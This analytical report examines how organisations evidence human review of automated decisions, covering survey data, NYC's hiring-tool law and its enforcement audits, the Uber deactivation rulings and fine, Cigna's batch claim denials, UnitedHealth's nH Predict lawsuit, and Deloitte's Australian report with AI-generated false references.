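Surveys give a rough picture of how organisations say they review AI outputs. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports on an employer survey in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that automates or supports managers' tasks, such as instructing, monitoring and evaluating staff. Interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI. Sixty per cent of managers said the software improved their decisions, while 28% were concerned about unclear accountability and 27% about a lack of explainability.

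The 60% figure is managers' opinion of their own decisions. In the Swiss experiment on maths test predictions, participants who could adjust estimates gave slightly worse answers but were more confident in them. The 28% figure is more informative, because a manager has little to gain from telling an interviewer that nobody is clearly responsible for a tool. It doesn't show how often that uncertainty affected a decision.

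The UK's central bank and financial regulator have repeatedly surveyed financial firms about their uses of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making. Firms described 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning they had designed the systems to involve human oversight for "critical or ambiguous decisions". They described only 2% of all uses as fully autonomous.

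These categories describe how a system is designed, so a lender could truthfully call its system semi-autonomous even if its staff approved every difficult case without reading the file. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* adds that 118 firms took part and 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete one. Staff can hardly review outputs well if their firm does not understand the system. The UK government's adoption plan for the sector notes that a newer survey is under way.

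The consulting firm McKinsey asked more directly about review in a 2024 survey, published in March 2025. According to AI Native Landscape, 27% of organisations reviewed all content from generative AI before using it, and a similar share reviewed 20% or less. Professional services firms were more likely to review everything. The answers measure how much content people review but not how carefully, so an employer whose recruiter spends five seconds on each AI-written summary could report that it reviews all of them.

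McKinsey's 2026 online survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Respondents from "high performers", the companies that gain most from AI, more often reported building human validation into their processes (ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*). These respondents made up about 6% of the sample, or roughly 100 people. Companies that do well may also have more money for review, which could explain the difference.

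In a 2026 survey of 950 senior business leaders by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, 78% lacked strong confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days, according to Digidai's blog post *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*. The 78% includes both executives who were fairly confident and those who expected to fail. A 2026 Deloitte survey found that 21% of respondents had a mature model for governing AI agents, according to TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. Both firms have a commercial interest in these results, since advisory firms sell help with audits.

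### Why the answers describe policy

A manager who answers a survey usually knows what the policy requires but has not watched anyone follow it. Suppose a researcher asks the employer in the hiring case how much AI output its staff review. The head of human resources honestly answers "all of it", because the policy requires full review and every completed vacancy has an approval on file. The researcher would then count this employer among those that review everything, although the recruiter opened only 50 of the 200 applications.

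Senior respondents may not know the rules either. In US states that regulate AI at work, 57% of human resources professionals were unaware of those policies, according to a 2026 report, also cited by Digidai, from their professional association, SHRM. Assurance from someone unaware of the rules would be weak evidence that the company complies.

Another problem is that respondents can interpret "review" differently. The chief AI officer of Cognizant, a technology company, told TechTarget that a person there must sign off on transactions that certain AI agents initiate. He could reasonably call that review, and a firm whose staff read every file could use the same word for what they do.

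Researchers would learn more by asking recruiters whether they opened the last application they rejected, how long they spent on it, and whether they could have invited the applicant without anyone's permission. Because recruiters have reasons to overstate their care, the researchers would also need to check a sample of answers against the logs. None of these surveys appears to have included such a check, so their respondents' admissions of weakness deserve more trust than their claims of success.

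### Auditing a city without a full list of its tools

An auditor who wants to compare claims of human review with case files first needs to know which tools an agency uses. New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli could not get a complete list for New York City. His office's audit of the city's AI governance covered January 2019 to November 2022 and examined a sample of agencies that included the police, the education and buildings departments, and the child welfare agency. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that his office found in a 2026 follow-up that the city had only partly carried out its recommendations.

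The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of AI tools. But it had no complete inventory, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for public concerns about AI systems. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report their own tools.

New York City's annual report on the algorithmic tools its agencies use serves as a public register. The March 2026 edition listed a record number of tools, according to the city's technology office. More entries make the register more useful, but the total doesn't show what agencies left out. If the agencies with the weakest review are also the least likely to report their tools, an auditor who samples from the register will overestimate the quality of review. The auditor could check for omissions by comparing the register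 with purchasing records and software accounts.

The audit concerned how the city governs AI, so it did not test whether an official had examined a particular output. That would require checking a sample of one tool's decision records. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to evaluate the tools' risks and create a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by September the city had announced little beyond six budgeted posts, according to Route Fifty.

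### When the employer decides whether the law applies

New York City also regulates hiring tools used by private employers. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool without a recent independent bias audit. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The audit compares the tool's scores or selection rates across sexes and across racial or ethnic groups, but it does not examine whether a recruiter reviewed the outputs.

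The law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an account by a law firm, sets out the city's interpretation. The employer must do at least one of the following:

- rely on the tool's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
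- use the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement

This definition depends on how the employer uses the tool, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. In the hiring case, the recruiter never opened 150 applications and the ranking alone determined those rejections, so the law probably applies. But the employer first judges whether it applies, and might describe the ranking as just one of several factors.

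Even an accurate description of the weights can mislead. Suppose the employer gives the tool's score a weight of 30%, and experience and qualifications 35% each. The score does not outweigh either of the other criteria, so the employer could argue that the law does not apply. But suppose recruiters give almost everyone between 68 and 72 out of 100 for experience and for qualifications, while the tool's scores range from 0 to 100. The most that each criterion can add to the difference between two applicants is

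experience: 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 points

qualifications: 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 points

tool's score: 0.30 × 100 = 30 points

The tool would then determine most of the order even though it has the smallest weight. An inspector could see this from the applicants' scores, but not from the employer's policy. Colorado's presumption largely removes this discretion because it applies once the employer has reviewed an output such as a rank or score.

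### Why a missing notice proves little

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices through these searches and follow-up enquiries to the employers. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

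These counts cannot show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many the law covered. If it covered only the 14 employers with published audits, then every covered employer had published one. If it covered all 267, only 5% had. The researchers call this problem "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer complied. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and whether the employer complied depends on which reason applies.

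| Possible reason | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses a tool but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has decided not to publish it | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
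| It notifies applicants by email or post | Not of the duty to notify |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers also asked employers about their findings, and 23 of the 26 that responded said the law did not apply to them. One employer used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. These replies show that employers use their discretion over the law's scope, but 26 self-selected replies are not enough to establish how often they use it correctly. The sample was also mostly employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent after an application.

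Employers probably withheld some of the missing audits. In interviews for a companion study, several audit providers mentioned clients that had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. An employer might do this because an unfavourable result could help someone sue for discrimination. A common warning level is a ratio of 0.8, at which one group's selection rate is four-fifths of the highest group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level, which is consistent with employers withholding unfavourable audits but cannot prove it.

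A longer search had similar results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits by early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching because the city keeps no public collection of audit reports. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved them.

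The study found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue. It cites an industry report that found more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The gap is large, but it doesn't measure the rate of violation, because some of that software only stores applications and some of the companies may not use a covered tool for jobs in New York City.

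### What the Comptroller found about enforcement

The State Comptroller has wider access to city records than academic researchers do. In December 2025 his office published an audit of how the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, examined procedures and complaint records, and tested the city's hotline. They judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

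The department had checked 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems. These included the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them and the way companies had published the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for a consultancy that sells such audits. The findings are potential violations because the Comptroller's auditors did not establish in each case that a company had broken the law.

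The department had a formal workbook for investigations but had not used it for these reviews. It also had not consulted the city's technology office. Its complaint records lacked details of the complaints and how the department had resolved them. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls never reached the department, and staff told one caller to complain to the employer concerned.

A more basic limit is that all 32 companies had already published bias audits. The department found the companies through lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Its review therefore concentrated on employers that had at least partly complied, and could not show how many others had wrongly decided that the law did not apply to them. The higher count by the Comptroller's auditors has the same limit because it comes from the same companies.

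Complaints are unlikely to fill the gap, because even an applicant who knows that an employer used a tool cannot see how much it influenced the decision. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors concluded the department could look for violations without waiting for a complaint, and rarely did.

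The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Its lack of evidence is therefore weak support for the claim that most employers comply.

The department agreed to use interviews, tool demonstrations and documents about how the tools work. A demonstration can show an inspector how a tool ranks applicants, but not how a recruiter uses the ranking. To test an employer's claim that a tool does not "substantially assist" hiring decisions, the inspector would also need the decision records for an actual vacancy.

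## Investigations and court cases in which review was examined

Court cases and investigations about human review raise four questions: what the organisation had said about the review, what records existed, what the court or investigator inferred from them, and what is still in dispute. The fullest answers come from cases involving the ride-hailing company Uber, because two courts and a regulator have examined how it deactivated drivers' accounts.

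### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. They argued that software had made the decisions, which would breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that the software only detected possible fraud. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber said that a specialised team then investigated the facts, and that two of its members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The district court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the claim.

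On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers, although Uber's account had hardly changed. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that the software applied dozens of rules and that under its protocols the two employees were to consider other facts as well. The court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given in Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024).

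Some of the court's reasons were stronger than others. Uber's own privacy statement told users that it made automated decisions to deactivate people identified as having committed fraud. This weakens Uber's argument that it did not, although privacy statements often describe a process loosely. The messages to the three drivers mentioned no specific conduct, which would be odd if two people had just studied what each driver did, but a company can investigate thoroughly and still send a vague message. According to Biber, the court also considered the team's location in Kraków, Poland. This proves little by itself, since employees can read a trip log as well there as in London.

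The lack of evidence that Uber contacted the drivers is more persuasive. The court saw no sign that Uber had asked any of the three drivers for their side of the story. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, reports that the court also had no examples or figures showing that the team spoke to drivers after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. A reviewer can sometimes settle a fraud case from trip data alone, so the lack of a conversation does not prove that nobody reviewed the case. But only Uber could show what its team had looked at, and it could also have told the court how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged.

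The two courts disagreed mainly about what proof was needed. The district court accepted a description of the control, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the control had operated in these drivers' cases.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had told him which behaviour led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that he had been interviewed beforehand. The Court of Appeal considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. It did not require a record of everything the reviewers thought, so an employer can defend a decision without an exhaustive file, and one documented conversation may be stronger evidence than a detailed protocol.

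Because the fourth driver lost on that point, the court also refused his request for an explanation, holding that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision covers only solely automated decisions. For the other three drivers, it rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber had to disclose the factors it took into account and their relative weight at an aggregate level, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Metikoš criticises the narrow reading of the right because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

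The dispute over information continued after the ruling. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions.

### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different set of deactivations. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, the case began with a complaint CNIL received in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation representing more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands.

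Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the decision to 17 August 2026. The authority confirmed it publicly on 21 August. Reuters and Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), which reports the authority's statement, both say the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) gives 2020 to 2022. The later starting date may come from confusion with the year of the complaint.

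The authority found Uber in breach for letting software make decisions with serious consequences for drivers and for not properly informing drivers about those decisions. According to CNIL, the first breach covers temporary deactivation for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivation for low customer ratings, because there was a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. CNIL mentions checks and an analysis of the evidence but describes neither, so its statement does not show which records supported the finding.

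The Court of Appeal examined permanent deactivations for fraud, where Uber claimed that two people had reviewed each case, and judged that Uber had not proved the review was genuine. The authority found that there was no review at all, and the fraud cases it described were temporary suspensions, so the fine is not a second ruling on the team in Kraków. A complete absence of review should also be easier to establish than a review that was not genuine, because an investigator can check whether the software blocks an account without anyone's approval as soon as a rating falls below a threshold.

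Uber disputes part of the finding. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, but the authority found that software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. A record of who decided each of those deactivations, when, and on what evidence could settle the matter.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. That figure covers only one year and excludes the fraud suspensions. It also weakens any argument that human review would have been impractical, because 126 reviews at 30 minutes each would take 63 hours a year.

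It is harder to decide whether temporary suspensions should wait for human review. If a driver is defrauding passengers, waiting could cost passengers money, and a short block that a person checks the same day does much less harm than a permanent one. But a driver wrongly blocked on a Friday evening may lose the best-paid hours of his week before anyone reads the file. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, stressed that drivers lost their income suddenly and insisted that a person should have looked at the decisions first.

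According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber ended the practices years ago, and its current policies include human review and a way to dispute a decision. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the authority agrees the conduct has stopped. Neither claim shows how well Uber's current reviews work. The policies Uber describes are stated controls, much like the procedure it described to the district court.

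PPC Land reports that Uber has appealed. The fine is about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, so a court could reduce the amount without rejecting the finding. Drivers may bring further claims. The Swiss group PersonalData.io told Reuters that it is preparing a class action for compensation. In a separate collective action, WIE International alleges that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation also breach Article 22, according to a court document published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

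### Cigna's batch denials

Journalists obtained internal records showing how long reviewers at the US health insurer Cigna spent on claims, whereas the court in the Uber rulings had little evidence of what the reviewers did. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination was not on a list of accepted ones, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off on the denial. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors submitted 50 denials in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

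Patients had reason to assume that a doctor had reviewed their claims individually. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a letter from a Cigna medical director refusing to pay for a blood test as medically unnecessary. A patient could not tell from such a letter that the doctor may have signed it as one of a batch.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI, that it used to check codes on common, low-cost procedures and pay claims faster. It also stressed that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. This differs from refusing an operation in advance, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters for laws that apply only to AI, but it makes little difference to the question of review, because a doctor can approve output without reading it just as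 easily when it comes from a simple rule as when it comes from a complex model.

### What time per case can prove

An average time can put a limit on how many files anyone read. Suppose a doctor spends a total time T on n cases, and reading one file takes at least m seconds. The number of files read, k, cannot be greater than T/m. If the average time per case is t = T/n, then

k / n ≤ t / m

Cigna's doctors spent about 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, on 300,000 denials. The limit depends on how long a minimal reading takes.

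| Shortest possible reading | Most files the doctors could have read | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 36,000 | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 12,000 | 4% |
| 1 minute | 6,000 | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 1,200 | 0.4% |

Even on the most generous assumption, at least 88% of the files went unread during the recorded time, however the doctors divided that time between cases. The sorting rule therefore very likely determined most of the denials, because a doctor who does not open a patient's file has no medical reason to disagree with the rule.

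If a nurse had already examined each file, or the doctors had read the files before opening the approval screen, 1.2 seconds would be only the time it took to record a conclusion. The former doctor's description makes this unlikely at Cigna, but someone who had only a log would need to rule it out. Doctors may also have helped to draw up the list of accepted combinations, in which case medical judgement went into the rule but not into its application to a particular patient.

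A reviewer can correctly deny a claim with an incorrect code after one glance, so a short review time does not show that a denial was wrong. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to reopen a random sample of the 300,000 files.

Long review times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a reviewer who knows that her manager monitors the times can leave a file open without reading it. An average can also make review look more thorough than it was. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 100 cases and no time on the other 900 averages one minute per case. An organisation that uses review times as evidence should therefore look at their distribution rather than rely on the mean.

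### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns a tool that may have influenced decisions even where staff handled each case. The tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it for people in Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the public health cover for older Americans. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used the tool's predictions in place of doctors' judgement and cut off payment too early.

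UnitedHealth replied that it did not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide to the care a patient might need, and said that physicians made the decisions under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

According to the medical news site STAT, managers set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, which raises doubts about how free staff were to depart from that guide. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, an employee who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten another's to compensate. Either way, a close match between predicted and actual stays would not show that the predictions were medically right, because staff would have been aiming for that match.

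In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law took precedence, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. The contract claim was based on UnitedHealth's own plan documents, which described coverage decisions as the work of clinical staff and physicians and did not mention AI. A company's statement that people make its decisions may therefore be a promise that customers can enforce.

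The judge was deciding only which claims could go ahead, so he made no finding on how the company used the tool. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The most useful documents would show what each physician saw, including whether the predicted date was on the screen, and what happened to staff who missed the target.

The families' complaint alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would produce about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. Such a high reversal rate suggests that something was wrong with the denials people challenged, but the share of mistaken denials among all 10,000 could be different. Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, while very ill patients may be unable to, however strong their case.

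### Two laws on a clinician's own judgement

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from leaving decisions on medical necessity to an AI tool. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any AI tool an insurer uses in its reviews must take account of the individual patient and not rely solely on group data.

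Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review any refusal of a claim or treatment request on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

The requirement to review cases individually is a direct response to batch sign-offs. Under such a rule, a log showing 50 denials in ten seconds would be strong evidence of a breach, even without proof that any of them was medically wrong. But neither law sets a minimum time per case. Under both, as under Article 22, a doctor may be able to read a file and still rely mostly on the tool's recommendation.

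Proper review would also be expensive. Five minutes for each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would take 25,000 hours. A doctor works roughly 320 hours in two months, so the company would need about 78 doctors doing nothing else. Both laws require a clinician's judgement for refusals but let insurers automate approvals, so an insurer might decide instead to pay small claims without questioning them. Patients would probably welcome that, but premiums could rise if many of the claims were unjustified.

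These state laws do not cover everyone in the two states. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage, so the laws would not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. Employers' self-funded health plans also fall largely outside state insurance law. Medicare's own rules require a suitably qualified health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity.

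### False references in a government report

Deloitte's report for the Australian government shows how review can fail when the AI output is text. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to examine an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

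The original report did not disclose any use of generative AI. The corrected version, published in October 2025, disclosed that the team had used a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Deloitte acknowledged that some references were wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance and recommendations had not changed.

Someone should have caught the errors by checking the references against their sources before a partner approved the report. This required no special expertise, since a library catalogue search would have shown that the book did not exist. Checking that all 141 references in the original list existed would have taken about seven hours at three minutes each, a small part of a contract that size. Checking that each source supported the claim would have taken much longer, but anyone who looked for the invented quotation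 in the judgment would have found it missing.

The department could also have checked the report when accepting it. It could reasonably expect a consulting firm to have checked its own references, and Deloitte may have expected the client to read the draft closely. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar risk in their hiring example, in which two overseers each leave a problem to the other. If the department did not know which passages came from a language model, it was less able than Deloitte to see the risk.

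No public record of the case shows who checked the references, or whether anyone did. The disclosure listed the tool but no reviewer. A column in the reference list with the checker's initials and the date they opened each source would have shown where the process failed and made it harder to leave the checking to someone else.

It is still disputed whether the AI output shaped the findings. Replacing a false reference leaves a conclusion intact if the authors had reached it from other evidence. Rudge pointed out that the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. But the authors may have known the literature and cited it carelessly. Comparing the two published versions cannot settle this, though drafts could help if they show whether each claim came before its supporting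 evidence.

### How these cases came to light

All of these cases became public because somebody suspected a failure and was able to pursue it. A human rights organisation supported the French drivers. Van Terheyden had the medical training to question his insurer's reasoning, and Rudge recognised the name of a colleague who had never written the book in question. The failures might not have become public if the drivers had lacked support, the patient had simply paid the bill or the reader had worked in another field.

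The number of known cases is therefore a poor measure of how common such failures are. If 1,000 organisations use human review, five known cases could mean that it failed at 50 of them and one failure in ten became public, or that it failed at 500 and one in a hundred did. Fuller records could also raise the number of known cases without any change in the quality of review, because they make failures easier to prove.

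Effective review is seldom investigated, so these sources contain few examples of it. One is the case of the fourth Uber driver. A court learned of his interview only because he sued alongside three other drivers whom Uber could not show it had contacted.
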